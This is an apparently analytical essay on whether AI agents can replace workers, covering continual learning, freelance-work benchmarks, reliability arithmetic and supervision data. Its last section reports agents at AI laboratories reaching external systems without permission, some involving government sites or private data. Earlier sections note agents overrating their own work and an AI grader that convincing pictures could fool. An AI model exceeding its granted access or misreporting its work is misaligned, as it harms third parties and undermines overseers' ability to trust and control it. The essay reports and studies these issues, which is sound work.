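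The fourth experiment most resembles office work. Agents carried out chains of actions in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. On three-step chains, a written playbook raised the success rate of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent. Fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's rate from zero to 40 per cent. But the smaller model learned from a stronger agent's successes, which is more like training by an expert than learning from experience. Both improvements shrank on longer chains, and the smaller model completed only 6.7 per cent of ten-step chains.

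Harrington and colleagues conclude that continual learning isn't a single ability, and that rewriting prompts isn't enough in most of the situations they tested. The first conclusion is persuasive because every method that did well in one test did badly in another. The second may not apply to the best models. The researchers ran Qwen3-8B, a small model, without extended reasoning, whereas Opus 5 made good use of its notes in Li and colleagues' games.

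The study also doesn't settle whether Patel's favoured method works. In its version of SDFT, the teacher was the model from the previous stage of training, not a model with a session in its context. A student trained to stay close to its earlier version should keep old skills well but correct old errors slowly, and SDFT did both to some extent.

### What laboratories had released by late 2026

Anthropic's Amodei said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

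The products that followed mostly stored what they learned as text. In May 2026 Anthropic launched a research preview of a feature, also called dreaming, for its Managed Agents platform. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a scheduled process that looks for patterns in past sessions and curates the agent's memories. According to The Decoder, it reads the existing memory and up to 100 sessions, removes duplicates and outdated entries, and writes a new, organised memory while leaving the original intact. This is much closer to tidying a notebook than to the rehearsal Patel has in mind, and it doesn't change the model's weights.

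Text memory can still be useful. In *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, Anthropic reports that the Japanese company Rakuten cut its agents' first-pass errors by 97 per cent. This is weak evidence about other firms, because it is a customer's result in a vendor's announcement, without details of the tasks or the comparison. OpenAI's Codex similarly uses notes with searchable history.

Work on updating the weights themselves was mainly at the research stage. Google's Titans design adds a small memory network that updates its own weights when the input is unexpected, while the main model stays fixed. Hope, a later Google design, has blocks that update at different speeds, so some absorb new information quickly and others preserve older knowledge. In one experiment, a model had to learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, it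 lost the first language when it learned the second, but a version with three update speeds kept nearly all of the first.

These were small trials. The largest Titans model had 760 million parameters and the largest Hope model 1.3 billion, although the researchers also modified an existing model with 8 billion. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Hope was probably just forgetting a little less. Google hadn't tested whether Hope could acquire new skills in realistic settings. NVIDIA published a related technique, which S&P Global (2026) describes as updating a model's weights while it reads. The founders of Engram, a start-up, explain in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that they want to give everyone a model that is always training.

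No leading laboratory appears to have released a general-purpose model that updates its weights separately for each employer as it works. Cost is one likely reason. A provider normally loads one set of weights and uses it to process many customers' requests in batches, but separate weights for each customer would break up those batches. For a model the size of Llama 3 70B, each customer would also need another 140 gigabytes of weights, or 1.4 gigabytes if training changed only 1 per cent of the parameters.

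Safety is another concern. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that if a model keeps learning after release, the safety tests it passed beforehand may no longer be valid. Lessons stored as text are easier to supervise. Anthropic's memory feature records which session each note came from and lets the customer restore an earlier version. A bad lesson stored in the model's weights would be much harder to find.

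### How Patel's view moved

In June 2025 Patel couldn't see how continuous learning would fit into language models. By December he expected laboratories to release something they would call continual learning in 2026 and improve it gradually, but he thought human-level learning would take another five to ten years. In his 2026 essay, he describes several methods he thinks should work and imagines how they might fit together by the end of 2027.

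In that picture, an agent works with someone for a week and gets a thumbs up or thumbs down. If the week went well, self-distillation, dreaming or some other method puts what the agent learned into the model's weights. The improved model then takes on slightly less familiar work. This is a sketch of what could happen, and Patel doesn't withdraw his 2032 estimate for AI that learns as well as a person does in every white-collar job.

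The sketch softens his dilemma. He now treats the laboratories' practice tasks as a way to make an agent competent enough to start getting real-world experience. Training on those tasks is then a stage before learning on the job, so it needn't mean that such learning is far away. The sketch also brings him closer to premise 3, because most of the parts he describes already exist in some form, though nobody has shown that they work together on a real job.

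He hasn't changed his mind about notes. In a footnote he returns to the saxophone example and repeats that a model can't accumulate new skills by passing messages to itself. He also complains that 30 to 50 per cent of a laboratory's compute goes to serving customers and that the model currently learns nothing from this work, although it involves real organisations and real mistakes. Amodei would answer that an agent can do most of this learning without changing its weights. An employer could test the two views by giving two copies of an agent the same six months of work, letting one keep notes, distilling the other's experience into its weights, and comparing their work in the seventh month.

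## Tests on whole pieces of paid work

To test premise 4, that the separate improvements add up to a worker, researchers need tasks that use all of them at once. Since late 2025, several groups have tested agents on whole pieces of professional work and checked whether the results were good enough to hand over.

### 240 freelance projects

The best-known test is the Remote Labor Index (RLI), which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, runs with the data company Scale AI. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues recruited 358 experienced freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025). They added projects from other sources and discarded any with missing or unsuitable material, which left 240 projects.

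The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work and include architecture, product design, animation, audio, data analysis and game development. Together they represent over 6,000 hours of human work worth over $140,000. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are much higher, at 28.9 hours and about $630, because a few projects took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

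Each project consists of a written brief, the client's files and the professional's finished work. The agent sees only the brief and the files, and must produce everything the client asked for. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as satisfying the brief at least as well. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass this test. Mazeika and colleagues rejected detailed marking schemes because a design could satisfy every item and still fall below a professional standard.

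Three evaluators vote on each project. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the public leaderboard, reports 94.4 per cent agreement between them. High agreement was easy to reach because the early agents failed nearly every project and many of the failures were obvious. The standard is demanding, because the agent's work is compared with a sample that a professional chose to sell. A second competent freelancer would probably fail to match some of those samples.

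Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves clients, such as tutoring or customer service. They also left out search-engine optimisation, which takes time to show results, and back-end programming, which evaluators can't easily inspect in a web viewer. Most of the remaining work produces something people can look at or listen to.

### From 2.5 to 41.3 per cent

Scale AI's *The Remote Labor Index* reports that the best agent in October 2025, a commercial product called Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 per cent. Manus earned $1,720 of the $143,991 available, or 1.2 per cent, so the projects it completed were cheaper than average. Agents did best at sound effects, logos, reports and data retrieval.

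The table shows how the rates have risen. The figures up to Fable 5 come from the leaderboard and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The last three come from Anthropic's published comparisons, as Hinchcliffe reports in *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026). The final column converts each rate into a number of projects.

| System | Published | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
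|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | by February 2026 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

Some reports give Fable 5's rate as 16.1 per cent. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had graded only 218 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. A rate of 16.1 per cent fits 35 successes out of 218, and 15.8 per cent fits 38 out of 240. Fable 5 later became available again, so the evaluators probably graded the other 22 projects and passed three of them.

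The restored model had a new safety filter that sent some requests to Opus 4.8 instead. The filter probably made little difference, because Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* found that it mainly affected programming and left results on other professional work essentially unchanged.

The jump to 41.3 per cent is the largest so far. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes improvements in coding, reasoning and vision, and vision is especially useful for projects with so many drawings, models and videos. Fable 5.2 completed 48 more projects than Opus 5.5, far too many to be due to chance. But the comparison comes from Anthropic, which sells both models, and a larger budget or better harness could explain part of the gap.

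Smaller differences are less reliable. If the 240 projects were a random sample of such work, Fable 5's 38 successes would be consistent with a true success rate of about 12 to 21 per cent. The five-project difference between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could easily be due to chance.

Over the whole period, the best rate doubled about every three months. Hinchcliffe warns against projecting that pace forward, and it can't continue for long, because one more doubling would bring the rate to 83 per cent and a second would take it past 100.

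### Better models and a better set-up

The test conditions also improved. In the first round, agents could spend at most $30 on each project. They had only an hour for each one and a computer with little of the relevant software installed (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*). A freelancer who needed 30 hours to arrange a song would have struggled under similar restrictions. The organisers had already extended the time limit and installed more software before they tested Opus 4.5, which still scored under 4 per cent.

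For the July 2026 results, the Center for AI Safety ran the Claude models in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, and added a tool for controlling the screen. Each agent had up to 24 hours, a Linux desktop with over 30 professional programs, and a powerful graphics processor if the project needed one. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token. Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on Linux, so agents still had to use free alternatives.

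The new set-up also included a worker-critic loop. One agent does the project, and a second agent reviews it as a demanding client would, by opening the files, taking screenshots and checking them against the brief. The worker revises the work and the critic reviews it again, until the critic is satisfied or the budget runs out. The loop is useful because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work, and it lets them use extra money to improve their results. The Center for AI Safety says the loop improved results, but doesn't say by how much.

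The rise since 2025 therefore reflects both better models and better elicitation, meaning ways of getting more out of a given model. No model on the leaderboard has a score in both the old and new set-ups, so the scores don't show how much each contributed. The cleanest comparison is between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which used the same harness and the same kind of critic. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but the organisers chose both budgets so that most projects would finish without reaching the limit. The doubling in score between these two therefore probably came mostly from the model. The earlier doubling, from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, could be due much more to the set-up.

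This mixture is a problem for the strong version of Aschenbrenner's argument, in which a model of roughly GPT-4's level needs only better conditions. It matters much less for the weak version and for premise 4, because he expected employers to benefit from all the improvements together.

### A ring that a client would refuse

In one RLI project, a client has an engagement ring with a rectangular stone and wants to see it with a marquise-cut stone, which is long and pointed at both ends. The client supplies a photograph and a table of specifications. The freelancer has to deliver a 3D model of the new ring and realistic pictures of it in rose gold and yellow gold.

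In the 2025 tests, an agent given what seems to be the same project ignored the client's picture and generated two new ones. They looked amateurish, and the rings in them didn't match. By July 2026 Fable 5 could produce a 3D model and pictures that looked much better than any earlier agent's. But it made the prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, crude and rounded. The Center for AI Safety concluded that the work was still unprofessional on close inspection. A client who meant to have the ring made would probably send the design back or pay someone else to fix it.

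The automation rate counts both attempts as failures. It can therefore stay low while the work gets much better, then rise quickly once models stop making the last few mistakes. This may partly explain the recent jump, but confirming this would require a detailed comparison of Fable 5's failures with Fable 5.2's successes.

### Why people still do the grading

Another project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. A client who asked to see the pictured room from another angle would have found that it didn't exist in the model. The critic agent didn't prevent this either.

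An evaluator has to open the 3D file to notice the problem, and agents are still weak at using that kind of software. This is the Center for AI Safety's explanation for why its attempt to automate the grading failed. It built an AI judge that opened both deliverables and decided whether a client would accept the agent's. It adjusted the judge's threshold until the judge's overall pass rate on four earlier systems matched the human evaluators' rate of 3.3 per cent. It then tried the judge on two new models:

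| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could still be useful for comparing them. But a firm that used it to decide which work to send to clients would send out a lot of bad work. It would also be a poor source of rewards for reinforcement learning, because a model could learn to produce convincing pictures without doing the work they are supposed to show.

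### Longer projects weren't harder

The organisers had recorded how long each project took a professional. Agents' success rates were flat or rose slightly with project length, so METR's time horizons don't describe this kind of work well. Agents could finish in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, yet they failed at some things that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a fast-moving game.

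The pattern is rough, because even Fable 5 had only 38 successes to divide among the task lengths. It also mixes different kinds of work. A long illustration project may be easier for an agent than a short transcription, even though it is harder than a short illustration project. On OSWorld 2.0, where the tasks are more alike, success did fall with length.

Still, the result matters for Aschenbrenner's forecast, which relies heavily on how long a model can keep working. On the RLI, an agent's chance of success depends more on the kind of work. In music, for instance, longer reasoning won't help much if the agent can't hear that a note is wrong.

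### Office work: GDPval and APEX-Agents

The RLI may understate how well agents would do in an ordinary office, because it includes tasks that a typical office worker never has to do, such as animating a film or designing a ring. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham, who work with Epoch AI, compared the RLI with two other tests that are closer to office work.

OpenAI's GDPval tests AI models on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quotation from a customer's request and a price list. The tasks take professionals about seven hours on average. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and pick the better one or call it a tie. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60 per cent of these comparisons and tied 14 per cent, for a combined score of 74 per cent.

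APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. In one, the agent must decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law. The relevant documents are in a file system that also contains another client's papers and other countries' privacy rules. An AI model marks the answers against a list of facts. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in February, at 30 per cent.

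GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 71 per cent of GDPval tasks and 2.5 per cent of RLI projects, though at different reasoning settings. Newer models have probably passed both scores, but the tests still differ in the work they cover. GDPval mostly involves research and writing, and its answers are usually documents or spreadsheets, which models handle far better than video or 3D design.

Task length doesn't explain the gap between the two office tests, since APEX-Agents tasks take experts only about two hours. APEX-Agents may be harder because the agent has to find the right material among irrelevant files, while a GDPval task supplies the necessary files or leaves the agent to search the web. This comparison is also imperfect, because Mercor revised its tasks to make them harder for models, and because satisfying a list of required facts is different from producing work that an expert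 prefers.

Brand and Burnham suspect that the scaffolding in all three tests led to underestimates of the models in some cases. The APEX-Agents harness had 79 tools, many of which repackaged well-known programming tools that models could have used directly. The agent also had to manage the list of tools itself. The models might have done better in a coding harness such as Claude Code.

### Agents' Last Exam

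*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han et al., 2026) tries to cover a much wider range of professions. Over 250 experts helped build its 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, from law and finance to manufacturing and agriculture. The experts contributed projects that had taken them days or weeks to complete. In one type of task, an agent has to move a running cheetah from one video into another, which means tracking the animal, cutting it out of each frame and matching the colours.

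Computer programs check most of the results. Many tasks have a basic condition that the work must meet to score any points. For example, if an agent writes instructions that would make a machine tool collide with something, it scores zero however accurate the rest of the work is.

Sun and colleagues divide their public tasks into three groups. The 67 "Near-Term" tasks are those current agents can partly do, the 55 "Full-Spectrum" tasks include at least one from every field, and the 38 "Last-Exam" tasks are the hardest. The table shows the share of tasks agents completed in full in the June 2026 results.

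| Model and harness | Near-Term | Full-Spectrum | Last-Exam | All public tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 38.1% | 22.7% | 0% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.5 in ALE-Claw | 32.8% | 23.6% | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw | 35.8% | 18.2% | 0% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.5 in Cursor | 32.1% | 20.0% | 2.6% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5.5 in Droid | 29.9% | 16.4% | 2.6% | 19.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Cursor | 29.9% | 20.0% | 2.6% | 20.4% |
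| Claude Opus 4.7 in ALE-Claw | 28.4% | 18.2% | 0% | 18.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in OpenClaw | 26.9% | 10.9% | 0% | 15.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 20.9% | 12.7% | 0% | 13.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | 34.3% | 20.9% | 0% | 22.0% |

On the hardest tasks, a success rate of 2.6 per cent means one success out of 38. Agents got some of this work partly right, but the best average score, which includes partial credit, was only 12.8 per cent.

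The harness made a moderate difference. GPT-5.5 completed between 19.1 and 24.0 per cent of all tasks, depending on the harness. Opus 4.7 did worse in Anthropic's own Claude Code than in Cursor, another company's product. ALE-Claw, a simplified harness the researchers wrote, did about as well as the commercial ones. Sun and colleagues estimate that among well-built systems, the choice of model accounts for about three times as much variation as the choice of harness.

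Agents' Last Exam gives fairly direct evidence that strong individual skills don't automatically combine. GPT-5.5 in Codex scores 82 per cent on Terminal-Bench, which tests shorter command-line tasks, but it completed 23.3 per cent of the Agents' Last Exam tasks that run on Linux and don't require a graphical desktop.

Sun and colleagues also found that in roughly three-quarters of Opus 4.7's failures in Claude Code, the agent had misunderstood the task or chosen the wrong approach. They think the main problem was a lack of specialist knowledge, which led the agent to improvise a script when a professional would have used the proper software for the trade. This casts some doubt on premise 1, because if models often don't know how a profession does things, developers have more to teach them than Aschenbrenner's list of limits suggests.

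Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 also rank differently on the two main tests. Fable 5 completed two and a half times as many RLI projects as GPT-5.5, but slightly fewer tasks on Agents' Last Exam, where its runs cost about four times as much. Fable 5 may be better at work that has to look right to a client, a quality that an automatic check may not reward. Its larger RLI budget may also have helped. Either way, an employer couldn't rely on one overall score to choose between them.

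### The difference between a project and a job

Brand and Burnham reviewed the RLI, GDPval and APEX-Agents and argued that even very high scores wouldn't show that AI could automate a profession, because the tasks are too self-contained. The agent receives one set of instructions, works alone and submits its answer once. It can't ask the client to clarify what they want, and it doesn't have to consider the firm's policies or strategy. Someone has already decided that the work needs doing, written the brief and, in the RLI and GDPval, gathered the necessary files.

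Brand and Burnham expect AI that scores well on these tests to change jobs the way coding agents have changed programming. People would spend less time doing the work themselves and more time planning it, delegating it and checking the results. They see progress on the tests more as evidence of better assistants for separate tasks than of drop-in replacements for whole jobs.

I think this is the right reading of the scores. It matters more now than in February, when the best RLI score was about 4 per cent and nobody was likely to think a profession had been automated. It applies more to employees than to freelancers, and Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker is supposed to join a company. A freelancer's work often arrives as a separate project with a brief, so an agent that could complete nearly all such projects would compete with freelancers directly.

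A simple calculation shows how an agent can be useful without being a replacement. Suppose a professional takes 11.5 hours to do a project, the RLI median, and one hour to check an agent's attempt. If the attempt isn't good enough, the professional starts again from scratch. With an automation rate of p, the average human time per project is

1 + 11.5 × (1 − p) hours.

At Manus's rate of 2.5 per cent, this comes to 12.2 hours, so using the agent wastes time. The total falls to 10.7 hours at Fable 5's rate and 7.8 hours at Fable 5.2's, a saving of about a third. The firm still needs the professional in every case. The saving would be larger if the professional could repair failed attempts, and smaller if checking took longer.

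Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks rising RLI scores could have much larger effects. In *Import AI 464*, he wonders what will happen to online employment when the rate reaches 80 per cent, and expects organisations with very few people, or none, to take over parts of the economy. This could happen without a drop-in worker if new firms organised their business as a series of projects that agents can do. That would differ from the route Aschenbrenner described, in which the worker fits into existing firms. Someone would still have to write the briefs, unless agents learned to do that too.

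### What a test of a job would need

Testing whether an agent can do a job would require keeping it in a position for months. A company could fill one of two similar vacancies with an agent and the other with a new hire, and give both the same introduction, accounts and manager. With no prepared brief, both would have to work out what needed doing from meetings and messages, ask when something was unclear, and choose between requests from colleagues who wanted different things by the same afternoon.

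The company would need to count finished work, the time that colleagues spend helping the agent, and the cost of mistakes that turn up weeks later. An agent that completes twice as many reports hasn't replaced an employee if its manager spends all day explaining the work and correcting the reports. Comparing the agent's third month with its first would show whether it was learning the job. Existing tests of learning across assignments cover only a short series of tasks. The manager would also have to treat the agent much like any other remote employee, since premise 5 is that firms won't need to reorganise around it.

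One pair of vacancies would prove little, because the person might be unusually good or the manager unusually patient. A convincing trial would need many positions in several kinds of firm, which would be expensive and would require companies to let researchers study confidential work. It would also be slow compared with the pace of new models. Less than four months separated the RLI results for Fable 5 from the release of Fable 5.2, so a six-month trial that began in July would have ended after Anthropic had replaced the model being tested.

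A simulated firm would be cheaper, and researchers could restart it with each new model. They could fill it with old messages, half-finished work and simulated colleagues who change their minds, then have an agent do one employee's job for the equivalent of three months. The main weakness would be the colleagues, who would have to be as forgetful, busy and occasionally wrong as real ones for the test to be realistic.

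## Reliability, self-checking and staying within instructions

A trial in a real job would also test three qualities that scores on separate projects mostly don't measure. Reliability means succeeding nearly every time. Self-checking means knowing when one's own work is bad, so that someone can fix it before it does damage. Staying within authority means doing only what the employer has permitted, even when going further would finish the job sooner.

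None of these is on Aschenbrenner's list of five limits, though he did expect training to teach models to notice and correct mistakes. Leaving them out matters little to his argument if they are further limits that developers are already lifting, but if they are separate problems, they seriously weaken premise 2, which says that a short list of known limits holds models back.

Other people also found it hard to say what was missing. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, quotes Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, on why agents couldn't yet do the work of an employee or intern. Karpathy listed problems with intelligence, computer use and continual learning, which he expected to take about a decade to solve. His list doesn't include authority either. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, from August 2025, says current AI is missing something,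 but its author doesn't know what. It compares AI to computer graphics, where each year's films looked real until the next year's showed what they had lacked.

### A hundred steps at 99 per cent

As with long computer tasks, a small error rate on each step can ruin most attempts. If an agent had a 99 per cent chance of getting each of 100 independent steps right and never corrected a mistake, it would finish correctly only about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). The table gives other cases.

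| Success on each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

People aren't accurate enough to do well by this formula either. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) mentions research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. A clerk with that error rate who never checked their work would get through 100 trivial steps correctly only 37 to 61 per cent of the time. Clerks do better because they notice when a total doesn't match and go back to find out why.

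An agent can do the same. If it catches and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective error rate falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and its chance of finishing the 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 per cent. Halving the 1 per cent error rate would raise that chance only to 61 per cent. METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributes their growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, so models seem to have been learning to correct themselves.

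Agents can also do worse than the formula predicts, because one mistake often leads to others. If an agent misreads a customer number at step 5 and keeps using the wrong number, its later work will be consistent with the mistake, and nothing will look wrong. Its accuracy may also decline as its history gets longer. With 99 per cent success on each of the first 50 steps and 97 per cent on each of the last 50, the chance of finishing correctly is 13 per cent.

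### The gap between 50 and 80 per cent

Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, considers a 50 per cent success rate on a six-hour task essentially useless, because tasks at work depend on each other. An agent with that rate would complete three such tasks in a row one time in eight. At 80 per cent, it would complete all three about half the time.

METR calculates the 50% and 80% horizons from the same tasks and the same fitted curve. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon works out at about 70 minutes. METR also analysed the results in other reasonable ways, and the table includes three that correct for errors in the estimates of how long each task takes a person.

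| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6's results | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard curve | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 10 |
| Standard curve, corrected for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 6 |
| Same correction, with one slope for all models | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min | 5 |
| Standard curve, same correction, private tasks only | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min | 5 |

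The tenfold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is probably too large. Strong models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the standard curve flattens to fit these failures, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. To show this, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, while the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the change only improved the model's results.

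Even a fivefold gap is wider than the step arithmetic predicts. If every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, the 50% horizon would be ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.8 = 3.1 times the 80% horizon, whatever the risk. The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length vary greatly in how hard they are for a model. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager can learn which tasks the agent always fails and give them to someone else, but tasks with mixed results are harder to manage because the agent may fail at one it has completed before.

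In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) says that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time, particularly if mistakes are costly or hard to detect. For Opus 4.6, the 98 per cent horizon would be about 21 minutes under the constant-risk assumption, but about one minute if METR's standard curve were extended. Both figures are extrapolations, and the gap between them shows how little we can tell from existing data about very high reliability.

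METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, and that far fewer than 1% of them could be faulty. If errors in the test made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent would score only 98%.

### The same task five times

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured consistency by giving agents each task five times. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants. In τ-bench, an agent handles an airline's customers, changing bookings and issuing refunds under the company's rules.

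If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². Over five runs, an agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. This is a harsh penalty for one failure, but the difference between four and five successes matters in practice. An agent with an 80 per cent chance of success on each run will almost certainly succeed at least once in five runs, but has only a 33 per cent chance of succeeding in all five.

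The models became much more accurate over the two years, but their consistency stayed low. They often failed on one run at tasks they could solve on another. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and the cost of a run varied a lot, especially on GAIA. Kirgis, who worked on the study, reports that models with higher accuracy on GAIA were no more consistent overall, though they had improved somewhat at getting the same outcome each time.

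The consistency formula understates the progress an employer would see. A model that always fails a hard task gets a perfect consistency score, which drops when the model begins to succeed occasionally. This may help explain why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. It is a weaker explanation for low consistency on tasks that a model usually gets right, where further improvement should bring it closer to five successes out of five.

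Many agents also did worse when the same instruction was reworded, though they coped well when the researchers made tools fail or changed the format of the data. The newest models handled rewording only modestly better. This matters because a firm can't expect every manager to phrase requests in the same way, even if it standardises its data.

The study used only one harness for each benchmark. Its newest models were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so later models may be more consistent. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26. The agents looked both more accurate and better at judging their own work on those 26 tasks than on the full set.

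### Knowing which work to check

A firm can still use an unreliable agent if it knows which results to check. Suppose an agent processes 100 invoices and gets 10 wrong, but marks 20 as doubtful, including all 10 errors. A reviewer then needs to check only those 20. If the agent had marked 20 at random, the reviewer would have to check all 100 to find every error.

After each run, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent how confident it was. An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate. An agent that gets 90 per cent of invoices right would be perfectly calibrated if it reported 90 per cent confidence in every invoice, but this would not help a reviewer find the mistakes. For that, the agent must also be less confident in its mistakes than in its correct work, an ability the researchers call discrimination.

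Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on the airline tasks, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Models may therefore be reporting lower confidence in their work without having become much better at finding their mistakes. Kirgis gives the extreme example of GPT-5.4, which reported 25 per cent confidence in answers that were right about 75 per cent of the time. A firm could keep records to correct for that kind of bias, but not for ratings that fail to separate good work from bad.

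Agents on the Remote Labor Index, by contrast, tended to overrate their work. Models may be better at questioning a fact they have looked up than at spotting a fault in a 3D drawing.

Models also still give wrong answers when they could decline. Kirgis cites a test that measures, among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. In March 2026 the more capable models tended to have higher rates, and GPT-5.4 had a higher rate than GPT-5.2. A model can therefore be more capable than its predecessor and still be more misleading on the questions it can't answer. This is a serious fault in a worker, because colleagues have no obvious reason to check an answer that looks like all the others.

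### How much supervision OpenAI's agents needed

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, argues that people delegate work when they trust someone's skills and ability to work independently. He adds that much of AI research consists of tasks that take a person a few hours, such as cleaning data or launching experiments, and that these now fall within models' time horizons. METR, however, warns against inferring from a model's 50% time horizon that people can hand over all shorter tasks.

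OpenAI's experience supports the warning. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human labour. But in the preceding six months, counting only successful tasks, people had intervened at least once in over half of those that would take a person four to eight hours.

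A researcher may intervene even when the model doesn't need help, because they've changed their mind or want to add a detail, and a good human intern needs some of that input too. The figures also rely on an AI classifier to judge whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI excluded cases where the outcome was uncertain. Even so, tasks of less than a day with someone available to give direction fall far short of Aschenbrenner's weeks of independent work.

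METR points out that fewer interventions won't necessarily mean less supervision, because a better agent may fail in more complicated ways. If one agent needs ten corrections of three minutes each and its successor needs five of ten minutes each, the supervisor's work rises from 30 minutes to 50.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, is more pessimistic about OpenAI's data. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September, he read OpenAI's chart of success on research tasks as roughly flat and argued that agents could automate only short pieces of the research process. OpenAI described its success rates as generally rising from January to July. Naam's reading is hard to defend given OpenAI's later figures, in which the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October. By November, he was making the narrower claim that the length of task agents could complete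 with 80 per cent success had grown far more slowly since June than influential forecasts implied. This is a better argument, because an 80 per cent success rate is more relevant to delegation than a lower one.

Agents that need supervision can also speed up research considerably. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess, from a report on Anthropic, that AI caused most of a recent acceleration in the company's progress, perhaps 80 per cent. The report relies on private data and Anthropic's own measure of capability, so outsiders can't easily check it. The guess doesn't contradict OpenAI's intervention figures, because a researcher who directs several agents may get much more done and still be needed all day.

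### Acting within one's authority

In 2026 agents at AI laboratories reached external systems without permission. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?*, citing Axios, says that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which outside evaluators would consider a model's actions problematic. Some involved government websites or private companies' data. The total is hard to interpret without knowing how serious most of the incidents were or how many runs they came from, but the serious cases are worrying even if they are rare.

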